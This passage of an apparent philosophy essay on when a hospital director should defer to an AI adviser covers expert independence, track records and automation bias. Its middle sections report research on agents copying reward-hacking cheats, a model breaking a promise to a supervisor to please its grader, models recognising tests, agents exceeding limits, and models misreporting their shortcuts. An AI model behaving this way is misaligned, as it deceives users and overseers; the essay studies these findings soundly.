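where the upright bar means "given". When she then hears that the second adviser agrees, she should multiply them by

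*P*(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*).

For an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time, the second ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. For a blind follower it is 1 / 1, because he agrees with the first adviser whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman points out that the ratio can be 1 even if the second adviser often disagrees with the first. If the second agrees 40% of the time when the first is right and 40% of the time when the first is wrong, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.4, and his agreement is still worthless as evidence.

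Most real advisers are somewhere in between. Suppose the second adviser copies the first on half of all questions, chosen at random, and works out the other half himself. If B is better and the first adviser has said so, the chance that the second agrees is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If A is better and the first adviser has wrongly said B, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds that B is better to 6 to 1 and her confidence to about 86%.

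A second adviser can add something useful even if he already knows the first adviser's opinion. He might read the first adviser's reasons, look for problems the first adviser never considered, and agree only after finding none. His agreement is useful because he would have been less likely to give it if the first adviser had been wrong.

Counting the experts on each side can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose six consultants favour A, but five of them are repeating what the sixth taught them, and two consultants who have never met favour B. If each is right 80% of the time, the six count as one opinion and give odds of 4 to 1 for A, while the two give 16 to 1 for B, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 for B. Goldman reaches the same conclusion about evolution. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not expect a novice to believe them, because he thinks creationists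 depend more on their leaders' opinions. He also rejects John Pollock's suggestion that we assume experts are independent until we learn otherwise, since people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person.

This is a more serious problem for AI. Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so two models may make the same mistake even if neither has seen the other's answer. Suppose a flaw in the published research leads every available model to the wrong answer on one in ten questions like the director's. If B is better, the chance that they all answer B is at most 0.9, and if A is better, it is at least 0.1. Their agreement on B can therefore never justify odds of more than 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, however many models she asks. Five independent sources that were each right 80% of the time would give her odds of 1,024 to 1 if they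 all agreed. Once a few models have agreed, she would probably learn more from a source that could not have the same flaw, such as a small trial in her own wards, than from twenty more models.

Models can also copy each other directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some cheated to pass an automated check. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

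Vaid studied cheating, not honest mistakes, so the figures don't show how often one model would adopt another's wrong forecast. But they are a reason not to assume that agents that can see each other's work are independent. If the director wants opinions from several models, she should collect each model's answer before showing it any of the others. This prevents copying, but not mistakes the models share because of how they were trained.

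Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, recommends, as Hardwig did, that a layperson suspend judgement when experts disagree and she cannot rank them. He holds that authorities who contradict each other on a question within their own field cancel each other out until the field settles it. His example is the COVID-19 vaccine for children aged 12 to 15, which the British vaccination committee declined to recommend and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended. The British government authorised the vaccine a few days after the committee's decision, but Watson does not count this as the same sort of disagreement, because the committee was concerned with medical risks and benefits, while the government also weighed other things, such as disruption to schools.

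That distinction helps the director, because an adviser who prefers A because it is easier on the nurses has not disputed the AI's forecast about deaths. The advice to suspend judgement is right only when the two sides are equally credible.

### Ratings and credentials

The director could ask other experts about the adviser instead of the protocols. Goldman counts degrees, licences and professional posts as evidence of this kind, because an institution has vouched for the person who holds them. He treats them as another form of agreement, since examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. If the examiners are wrong about the fundamentals, their students will be too. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which found practitioners' expertise very doubtful despite their credentials.

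An AI can pass a professional examination, but the result is harder to interpret than a person's. Examiners can ask only a few hundred questions, and they assume that someone who answers those well has learned the rest of the subject in the usual way. A model may have very different strengths and gaps, and it may have seen the questions before. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

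Outside testers of this kind are the closest thing AI has to Goldman's raters of experts. The director should check what they tested, because a model can reliably refuse to help with chemical weapons and still give poor advice on choosing between A and B.

### Predictions that come due

Goldman thinks that an expert's record may be the best evidence a novice can get. At first, it seems impossible for a novice to judge that record, because she would need to know the right answers to tell whether the expert has been right in the past, and she doesn't know them.

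He solves this by noticing that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the claim that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether this was true, but on the day, anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has some way of finding things out that they lack.

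The same applies to repairs, such as the mechanic's work on the carburettor, because the owner can see whether the car runs properly afterwards. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. This matters in medicine because most people with a cold get better whatever they take.

He also argues that a good record is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor who finds the medicine that works has picked it from tens of thousands. The director's question has only two answers, so she needs a much longer record before she can rule out luck. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get ten such questions right in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. If 1,000 companies sold systems that did no better than a coin, at least one could probably advertise a perfect record on ten questions.

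Few people can look up the record of every adviser they meet. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness. Goldman replies that novices can use what they know about a few experts to judge many others. If an astronomer has an excellent record, a novice can reasonably expect similarly good records from the people she trained, and give weight to her word when she vouches for a colleague.

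This extension is riskier with AI. The closest equivalent of an astronomer's student is a new model from the same company, and models from one company can behave very differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Two models that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. A hospital that has tested one version of a system should test the next before relying on it.

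A bigger difficulty is that an AI's record usually comes from questions with checkable answers, and the director's question may not be one of them. A developer can let a system practise on millions of mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can mark millions of choices between treatment protocols. Suppose a system is right on 95% of the questions with an answer key, and the director thinks there is an even chance that this ability carries over to questions like hers. If not, she expects it to be right 60% of the time. She should then be about 78% confident in its recommendation.

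The director can do better by following the example of the eclipse and looking for questions that nobody could answer at the time but anyone can answer now. Large clinical trials settle some of these every year. Someone could give the system only the hospital records that existed before a trial reported, ask it which treatment would do better, and compare its answer with the result. The trial must have finished after the developer trained the system, or the system might just be remembering the answer. The director would learn far more from the system's record on forty such trials than from a high score on a medical examination, though she would still learn little about how it behaves when it has no reason to expect that anyone will ever check.

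### Interests, and the adviser's grader

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other is more credible. Goldman adds that interests can also distort an honest person's opinion. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But if the drugs in the two groups were equally good, about a third of the companies' favourable reports would have been unfavourable with non-profit funding.

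A novice can often find out who is paying an expert, so this is one of the easier checks. She will find it much harder to notice a bias shared by a whole field. If everyone in the field exaggerates the strength of their results to attract funding, for example, the other experts she consults will confirm the exaggeration.

The company that sells the AI has an interest in the director using it. The AI may also have a bias from its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so one cannot tell from a good record which the model has learned.

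*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and further trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and in the second copy's documents these preferences are reversed. The first copy should be the more honest of the two if the model cares what its developers want, and the second should be if the model is trying to please the grader.

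The test was a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish without using it. In a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

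The researchers also tested whether the model had just become more responsive to documents of any kind. They repeated the procedure with trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and with documents that set various authorities against each other. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between those other authorities.

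These numbers may not hold for the director's AI, because they come from one training run of an older model, the versions tested had received no safety training, and most of the tasks involved only short pieces of code. But the results do show that a model can be honest mainly because it believes honesty scores well.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that such a model may behave badly when nobody is grading it, because there is no approval for it to pursue. That is plausible, but their experiments varied what the grader wanted, not whether there was a grader. A model might instead keep giving the kind of answer that used to score well. That would be reassuring if the grader could tell which answers were true, but on a question like the choice between A and B, the grader probably couldn't tell either and would have rewarded the answers that looked most convincing. The director would then be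 getting advice from a model that had, in effect, been trained to convince people who could not check its answers.

How often agents actually cheat is a more direct, if cruder, measure. Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs.

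The director's system might cheat by reading 300 of the hospital's 4,000 records and reporting as if it had read them all. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when it does the work properly and 50% of the time when it does not. If it cut corners as often as GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in these tests, it would be right nearly 90% of the time. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, it would be right about 65% of the time. This calculation assumes that cheating rates carry over from one kind of task to another, which may not be true, but it suggests that the choice of model could matter more than the quality of the analysis.

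A low measured rate might also understate the true rate. Britain's AI Security Institute used another AI to review everything a model had done and flag any step outside the rules. It describes its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example, picked because it was striking, in which a more recent OpenAI model recognised that their scenario was a test and chose the answer it thought the testers wanted.

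The director also can't rely on asking the AI whether it cut corners. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and that when the testers asked them about it afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time. It would be safer to have the system log which records it opened. She could read that log without understanding the analysis.

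### Do people trust the advisers who deserve it?

People can have evidence about an adviser even when nobody can check the advice, but they may not use it. Researchers who study pilots, doctors and soldiers have found many cases of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1992 experiment, Mosier and colleagues had pilots deal with an engine fire in a simulator. Of the pilots given an automated checklist, 75% followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine, although the cockpit instruments showed that this engine was not on fire. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

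Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at contrary evidence they could easily have consulted. In the strong form, they have seen the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias. A 2023 study found that wrong recommendations made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and in one study of pilots, experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem that the system had failed to report.

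People may use the machine's answer to save effort, or because they believe the machine is better than it is. These explanations suggest different remedies. If overestimating the machine were the whole explanation, a hospital could solve the problem by telling its staff how often the AI is wrong. If people are mainly saving effort, it would help more to make the contrary evidence easier to see. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted people's mistakes when all the evidence was in front of them, but only weakly when they had to look for it.

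People are also more prone to the bias when a system recommends a particular action than when it only supplies analysis, and when it does not report its confidence in each case. An AI whose only output is "adopt B" recommends an action without reporting its confidence.

People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for cases where someone stops using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still makes fewer mistakes than people do. Both tendencies can affect good and bad systems alike, and the same person may make both mistakes with one system, relying on it too much when it is new and impressive, then abandoning it after one embarrassing error.

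Following a machine against contrary evidence is sometimes right. Suppose a warning system is right 95% of the time and an independent instrument is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the warning, so it is right about 83% of the time, and a pilot who can do nothing more to investigate should follow it. The pilots in the simulator did badly because the checklist was not reliable enough to outweigh the good evidence from their instruments.

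Jovchevski and colleagues count something as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so a director who follows a mistaken analysis that nobody could have checked does not show automation bias, however bad the result. She can still be careless about the adviser. If she followed the system despite having a report on her desk showing that it does badly in hospitals with many elderly patients, like hers, she would be making much the same mistake as the pilots.

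She and her staff can rely more on a better system than on a worse one, but nobody can expect them to follow the AI only when it is right, because they cannot tell which of its uncheckable recommendations are right. The hospital could test whether they do rely more on a better system, using 100 past decisions whose outcomes it knows. Half the staff would get advice from a system that is right 95% of the time, and the other half from one that is right 65% of the time, without being told which they had. Suppose the staff are right 75% of the time on their own. After the first 50 decisions, the hospital would show everyone the outcomes. The first group would have seen two or three mistakes and should keep following the advice. The second group would have seen about 17 and should go back to deciding for themselves. If both groups carried on as before, the staff's trust would not depend on how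 good the system was, and the hospital could not count on them to notice if it got worse.

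## Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing the advice with them

Suppose the director has looked into the AI's record and now accepts it as an epistemic authority, much better placed than she is to judge which protocol saves more lives. The AI recommends B. She had been leaning towards A, because her patients are older than most and she had heard of trouble with B at another hospital. According to the preemption view, the AI's recommendation replaces these reasons, and they no longer count for or against B. The total evidence view treats the recommendation as one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, that she should weigh with the others.

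### Raz on authority over action

Preemption began as an idea about obeying orders. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is roughly that authorities can help people do what they already have reason to do. It rests on three theses, which an example can illustrate. Suppose two surgical departments want the same operating theatre on Monday mornings, and the chief of surgery has to choose between them.

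The dependence thesis is that she should base her ruling on reasons that already apply to the departments, such as how urgent their patients' operations are, not on which surgeon she likes. The normal justification thesis is that she normally has authority over the departments if they would act on those reasons better by treating her ruling as binding than by trying to work out for themselves what the reasons require. The preemption thesis is that her ruling then replaces the reasons she considered. A surgeon who loses but still thinks his patients are more urgent should not turn up on Monday anyway, because she has already taken their urgency into account and her ruling would settle nothing if everyone reconsidered it.

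According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz thinks such a ruling gives people a reason to do what the authority directs, whatever that is, and also a reason not to act on certain other reasons. This exclusion can have limits. For example, a manager's instruction may require an employee to set aside the objection that another method would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is dangerous.

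Raz once thought that expert advice also excludes reasons. Moore (2023) disagrees in *Requiem for a Concept*, and reports that Raz apparently changed his mind. Moore points out that when a forecaster predicts rain, the reasons for and against having a picnic stay the same. Getting wet is just as unpleasant, and the forecast affects only whether one should expect to get wet. Moore seems right. The chief's ruling gives a surgeon a new reason to stay away on Monday, but the AI's recommendation does not make B any better for patients. If the AI's advice replaces any of the director's reasons, it must replace her reasons for *believing* that B is better or worse.

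This also protects preemption about belief from a well-known objection. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the normal justification thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Even if the two departments would do better by obeying a visiting surgeon, that doesn't give him a right to command them. But the director can let the AI's opinion replace hers without thinking that the AI has a right to anything.

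### Zagzebski on authority over belief

Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's theses to belief in a 2012 book, and *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys the debate that followed. In Zagzebski's version of the normal justification thesis, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out myself. In a second version, I judge that a belief I take from the authority is more likely to survive my own careful reflection than one I work out myself. The authority's belief then gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. I can still remember those other reasons. The director can remember that her patients are old, but she stops using this to decide whether B is better.

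Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks this standard for authority is too low. In his example, ignorant Al is very likely to be wrong if he thinks for himself and only slightly less likely if he follows sophomore Sue. Suppose there are five possible answers, and Al picks the right one 20% of the time and Sue 25%. Al does better by following Sue, but he should not believe her. Zagzebski admits that her standard needs some qualification here. Keren requires Al to have good grounds for thinking that Sue has good reasons, which is close to Hardwig's requirement. If Al has to pick an answer at once, though, he should still pick Sue's.

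Zagzebski's main argument for preemption comes from Raz and concerns how often people get things right. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The authority is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. If I sometimes override it on my own judgement, I will be right less often than if I always follow it.
3. If I let my own reasons count, I will sometimes override it.
4. So I should not let my own reasons count.

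### A worked example

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions like the choice between A and B, the AI is right 90% of the time and the director, judging alone, is right 60% of the time. Suppose too that their errors are independent, and that before anyone looks into the matter either answer is equally likely. Out of 100 questions, one would expect:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Director right** | 54 | 6 |
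| **Director wrong** | 36 | 4 |

The director and the AI agree on 58 questions, and the AI is right on 54 of these (about 93%). They disagree on 42, and the AI is right on 36 (about 86%). If the director always follows the AI, she will be right on 90 questions. If she sides with herself in a random quarter of the disagreements, she will be right on about 82. The second step of the argument is therefore correct.

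The third step is wrong in this example. If the director weighs her own opinion properly, she never overrides the AI, because whenever they disagree it is six times as likely as she is to be right. She gives the AI's answer to all 100 questions and gets 90 of them right, as she would by preempting. Only her confidence differs. If she preempts, she is 90% confident every time, and if she weighs, she is 93% confident when she agrees with the AI and 86% confident when she doesn't. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties people would have towards experts if preemption were false. In this case, the director's duty would be to weigh the AI's answer according to its record, which is enough to make her adopt it.

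The difference affects her choice of protocol only if the stakes put the threshold for acting between these figures. Suppose that switching to B would save 10 lives if the AI is right and lose 70 if it is wrong. She should switch only if she is more than 87.5% (70/80) confident that the AI is right. If she preempts, she switches every time and can expect to save 2 lives per decision (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70). If she weighs, she switches only when her own judgement agrees, and can expect to save 2.6 lives per decision (0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 70).

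This favours weighing, but it assumes that she really is right 60% of the time. If she is right only half the time but believes she is right 60% of the time, she will turn down half of the AI's recommendations for no good reason, and will save 1 life per decision when she could have saved 2. With these stakes, weighing helps only if she is right more than about 56% of the time. To have a good chance of telling 60% from 50%, she would need to know the outcomes of about 200 of her past judgements.

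I think the best argument for preemption is based on people's limitations, as Worsnip describes it in *Deference to Experts*. An ideal reasoner could give her own opinion the small weight it deserves, but real people tend to overrate their own judgement. They may therefore do better not to count it at all, especially if they would gain little by counting it correctly.

Keren also objects to Zagzebski's argument because someone deciding what to believe has a third option, which is to suspend judgement. There was no such option in Raz's original example, where someone is deciding whether to sell shares on a financial expert's advice, because putting off the decision amounts to not selling. If the director suspended judgement whenever she disagreed with the AI, she would have 4 false beliefs out of 100 questions instead of 10, but only 54 true ones instead of 90. Giving up 36 true beliefs to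 avoid 6 false ones makes sense only if a false belief is more than six times as bad as a true one is good. So Keren is right that following the authority isn't always the best policy, but suspending judgement would often be a worse one.

### Evidence the adviser has already used

The example assumes that the director's opinion contains information that the AI's does not. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, think that an authority will usually have considered a layperson's reasons already. Hexsel reconstructs their argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose the director hears how confident the AI is in B and then gives her patients' age some further weight. Even a small weight will make her confidence differ from the AI's. But she has good reason to think that the AI is better than she is at both collecting and evaluating the evidence,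 and so that its confidence is more accurate than hers. It would be irrational to adopt the less accurate confidence, so she should give age no further weight.

For example, suppose her patients' age favours A by 2 to 1, and everything else in the records favours B by 18 to 1. An AI that uses all of this evidence will put the odds at 9 to 1 for B, or 90%. If the director then lowers the odds because her patients are old, she gets 9 to 2, or about 82%, and has counted their age twice. But if the AI never had the patients' ages and got 9 to 1 from other evidence, she is right to lower the odds to 9 to 2.

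In symbols, let *H* be the hypothesis that B is better, *X* the AI's stated confidence in *H*, and *E* the director's own evidence. *E* should make no difference to her if

*P*(*H* | *X* and *E*) = *P*(*H* | *X*).

Statisticians would say that *X* screens off *E*, meaning that *E* adds no evidence once *X* is known. Someone who believes in weighing everything can accept this and give *E* no additional weight. The two sides therefore disagree less about principle than about how often authorities have used what laypeople know.

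Constantin and Grundmann also make exceptions. As Hexsel explains, a layperson may still use evidence from outside the authority's field, and evidence she has reason to think the authority ignored. In another of their examples, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. If a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet, she may trust what she sees, because the astronomer loses her authority on the question once anyone can settle it by looking. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would lose it even if the comet appeared on time. It would be simpler to say that looking provides very good evidence, which the layperson should weigh.

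Jäger doubts that we can rely on authorities to have considered everyone else's reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot made careful calculations for a long flight and decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, said this was nonsense, told him 5,500 feet was enough, gave him a different route, and set off in his own plane without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed, still not knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the original plan. The director is better off than Bocheński in one way, because she can find out which data the AI received.

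Preemption looks strangest when the director and the AI already agree. If she favoured B before the AI recommended it, preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on her own reasons and base it only on the AI's word. Jäger and Katherine Dormandy both think this leaves her worse off if her reasons were good. Dormandy argues that B is more likely to be the better option given both the AI's word and an independent reason than given the AI's word alone. That is true in the 90/60 example, where agreement raises the probability from 90% to 93%. It is false if the AI already took the director's reason into account in reaching its 90%. Jäger replies that "the AI favours B partly because of this reason" is a different fact from the reason itself, so the director can count both. But different facts can carry the same information, as a thermometer's reading and a nurse's note of that reading do.

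Dormandy makes a better point that if the authority turns out to be a fraud, someone who had kept using her own reasons would still have something to support her belief. I am less convinced by Dormandy's proposed rule that reasons supporting the authority's view add to its force while opposing reasons have none, because the authority has presumably considered and rejected them. The authority has presumably considered the supporting reasons too. A director who counted her own judgement only when it agreed with the AI would be 93% confident on 58 questions and 90% confident on 42. Her confidence would average about 92%, but she would be right on only 90 of the 100.

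Jäger also objects that preemption neglects understanding. A good teacher wants her pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and how those fit with the rest of the subject, rather than discard their reasons and copy her conclusions. Jäger calls someone who helps people in this way a Socratic authority, and such a person may not know the answer. This account of teaching is convincing, but it isn't an argument against preemption as a way of settling what to believe today. The director could accept the AI's advice now and keep studying the protocols.

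### Trust and precautions

Keren bases his own defence of preemption on what it means to trust someone. He holds that if you trust a babysitter, you think her trustworthiness gives you a reason not to install cameras throughout the house. More generally, trusting someone involves having a reason not to take certain precautions. Weighing a speaker's claim against all your other evidence is also a precaution against her being wrong, so if you trust her, you have a reason not to do it. Keren adds that if she is an authority, it would be irresponsible to form the belief by weighing the evidence yourself.

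He supports this by considering how people can criticise each other. If Trevor says "Trust me" and we believe him without considering our other evidence, he cannot complain that we failed to consider it. If Esther only gives us some good evidence and lets us draw our own conclusion, she could make that complaint.

Jäger has two replies. The first is that Keren may have described what this sort of trust involves, but he has not shown that it is rational to trust anyone in this way. The second is that trust comes in degrees, so one can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. For example, a patient may trust her surgeon deeply and still remind him which knee needs the operation.

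The argument is weaker still for AI, because the director may be able to rely on the AI but not trust it in Keren's sense. If so, checking the AI would no more insult it than running a second sample would insult a blood analyser. Her only reasons to skip a precaution would be that it would take too much time or money, or that she would do it badly.

### Outrageous advice and predatory experts

Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption altogether. One of her objections, which Worsnip thinks may be the most forceful, is that it gives the wrong result when an expert says something obviously absurd. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who has always given sound advice but one day tells her patient to take 4,000 pills a day, and agrees that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. But it is hard to explain how the patient could conclude this if her own opinions about medicine no longer count.

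Grundmann answers that laypeople can always use general reasons to stop deferring to an authority, for example if other authorities disagree with her, if she has made a mistake in logic, or if her claim implies something false about another subject. The patient in the case of the 4,000 pills has such a reason. She would have to swallow one every 22 seconds, day and night, and she needs no medical knowledge to see that this is impossible.

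But suppose the doctor prescribes 40 pills a day of a drug that the patient has been taking 4 of. Logic and arithmetic don't rule this out. The patient is alarmed because she knows a little about medicine, and she should certainly ring a pharmacist before taking them. A defender of preemption could say that her knowledge is evidence about the doctor, not about the right dose. If doctors write 40 for 4 once in 10,000 prescriptions, and only one patient in a million needs 40, a slip of the pen is about 100 times as likely as a real need for 40, which is a good reason to suspect a slip. But the one-in-a-million figure is itself an opinion about medicine, so the patient is still using her own view of the subject to judge her adviser.

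It doesn't follow that she should trust her own view over the doctor's. Lackey suggests that people could follow an authority except when they are sure it is wrong. Grundmann replies that laypeople are often sure and mistaken, and Hexsel adds that they may be sure because they know too little to see the difficulty. People with a little knowledge are much better at noticing that something needs checking than at working out the answer, so the patient should ring the pharmacist rather than choose a dose herself. Worsnip notes that the objection has less force against a consensus of experts, since scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive. It should also have less force against an AI that is much better than any human at its task, because some of its best advice will look odd to everyone.

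Lackey's other main objection concerns what she calls predatory experts, who use their authority to abuse people. Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator for USA Gymnastics, sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. Lackey considers a doctor who assaults a patient and assures her that the procedure is standard. Whether a procedure is standard is a medical question, so preemption seems to require the patient to believe him and set aside her own reasons for thinking otherwise.

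Hexsel replies that preemption applies only to what an authority actually believes, and this doctor is lying. That is little help to the patient, who cannot tell what the doctor believes. Hexsel's better reply is that if the assault has already begun, what is happening gives her plenty of reason to doubt the doctor's honesty, and preemption does not stop her from using it. But what is happening is also evidence that the procedure is not standard, so, as with the 40 pills, the same fact bears on both the adviser and the question. In practice it makes little difference whether a theory lets her use that fact directly or only as a reason to stop deferring.

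Lackey also argues that preemption would trap people who grew up in irrational communities. Someone raised by white supremacists might conscientiously choose white supremacists as authorities. Jäger answers that white supremacists are not authorities, because an authority must really be better placed to know, but he admits that this does not help anyone choose better ones. Weighing their advice with his own reasons would not help such a person much either, because most of those reasons came from the same people.

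### Weighing an AI's advice with almost nothing

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that several of these objections are stronger when the authority is an AI. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know, even when it has not. A human expert facing a question beyond his competence may hesitate or contradict himself, but an AI gives fewer such signs, so its users will find it harder to tell when to stop deferring. And a doctor who drops her own diagnosis in favour of an AI's unexplained one gives up her reasons without gaining new ones.

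Lange's first two points are good reasons to expect that people will defer to AI when they shouldn't, but they don't show that preemption is wrong when an AI has considered everything its user knows. The third point leaves out the reason the doctor does get, which is the word of a source with a good record.

Instead of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view of AI, on which the AI's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. Under the rule he draws from this, the user defers unless the question lies outside the field in which the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider. In any of these cases, she should withhold or reconsider her deference.

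That last step brings Lange's rule very close to the view he is arguing against. Constantin and Grundmann also let a layperson use evidence the authority ignored, and Grundmann lets her take account of disagreement among authorities too. If none of Lange's four conditions holds in the 90/60 example, then under his rule the director defers to the AI whether or not she would have chosen A herself. She ends up 90% confident in both cases, as she would under preemption, rather than 86% or 93%.

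Lange argues that his view should slow the loss of human skills, because people need to know their field to notice what an AI has missed. He also argues that it gives a reason for human oversight besides accountability, since an overseer can catch errors. Both advantages are plausible but limited. A doctor who defers in nearly every case will get little practice at anything except looking for exceptions, and she makes decisions more accurate only if the exceptions she finds are real. Lange also thought in 2025 that few AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. Systems have become much more capable since then, but capability alone does not meet his test, which requires sustained accuracy in the relevant field and some way for users to detect problems.

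The director probably has less to weigh than the 90/60 example suggests, because her general impression of A and B may add almost nothing once an AI has gone through all the records. If she would be right 52% of the time on her own, weighing makes her about 91% confident when she agrees with the AI and 89% confident when she disagrees. If she would be right 50% of the time, she ends up 90% confident in both cases, the same as if she had replaced her own reasons with the advice. Worsnip thinks that people below some threshold of competence are only likely to make things worse by including their own judgement. A layperson who cannot make sense of climate data, for instance, isn't irrational to leave her own judgement out. Jäger reports that moderate critics of preemption also accept it when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

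She may still have relevant evidence about the AI's weaknesses, or know local facts that it did not have, for example that the pharmacy ran out of B's drug twice last year. She can find out whether the AI had the pharmacy's records without understanding its analysis. But she cannot easily tell how much the shortages matter, because that depends on how patients do when they miss doses, and she would need the analysis she can't assess to work that out.

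Lange suggests that a user in this position could give the AI the missing fact and ask it again. This is sensible, since the AI is better placed to judge how much difference the fact makes. But a system that tends to please its users might switch to A just because the director sounded doubtful. She could test for this in twenty fresh sessions. In ten she would mention the shortages, and in the other ten she would mention, in the same worried tone, that the pharmacy is being repainted. If the AI switches to A about as often in both, it is probably responding to her tone, and she should not treat the switch as evidence that the shortages matter.

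## Preferring to let the adviser choose

The director could also delegate the choice of protocol to the AI instead of weighing its advice. She would have to decide whether to delegate before she knew what the AI would pick. Decision theorists have worked out when someone in her position should expect to do better by delegating than by choosing for herself, and it depends on how far she should defer to the AI's beliefs.

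### Matching the expert's probability

The simplest rule for deferring to an expert's beliefs is the reflection principle. If the director learns that the AI is 70% confident that B is better, she should become 70% confident too. In symbols, with *H* again standing for "B is better",

*P*(*H* | the expert's probability for *H* is *t*) = *t*.

*Evidence* credits the principle to Bas van Fraassen, who published it in 1984, and applies it to someone wondering whether a plane is safe. If she learns that the evidence makes safety exactly 70% likely, it seems obvious that she should be 70% confident the plane is safe.

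The principle breaks down when the expert is unsure of being the expert. Suppose the director resolves to defer to whichever of two AI systems, X and Y, has the better record, without knowing which that is. X itself gives only a 70% probability to being the better one. If she supposes that X is the better system, then by reflection she should adopt all of X's probabilities, including that 70%. But under that supposition, her own probability that X is better must be 100%, so she cannot adopt all of X's probabilities.

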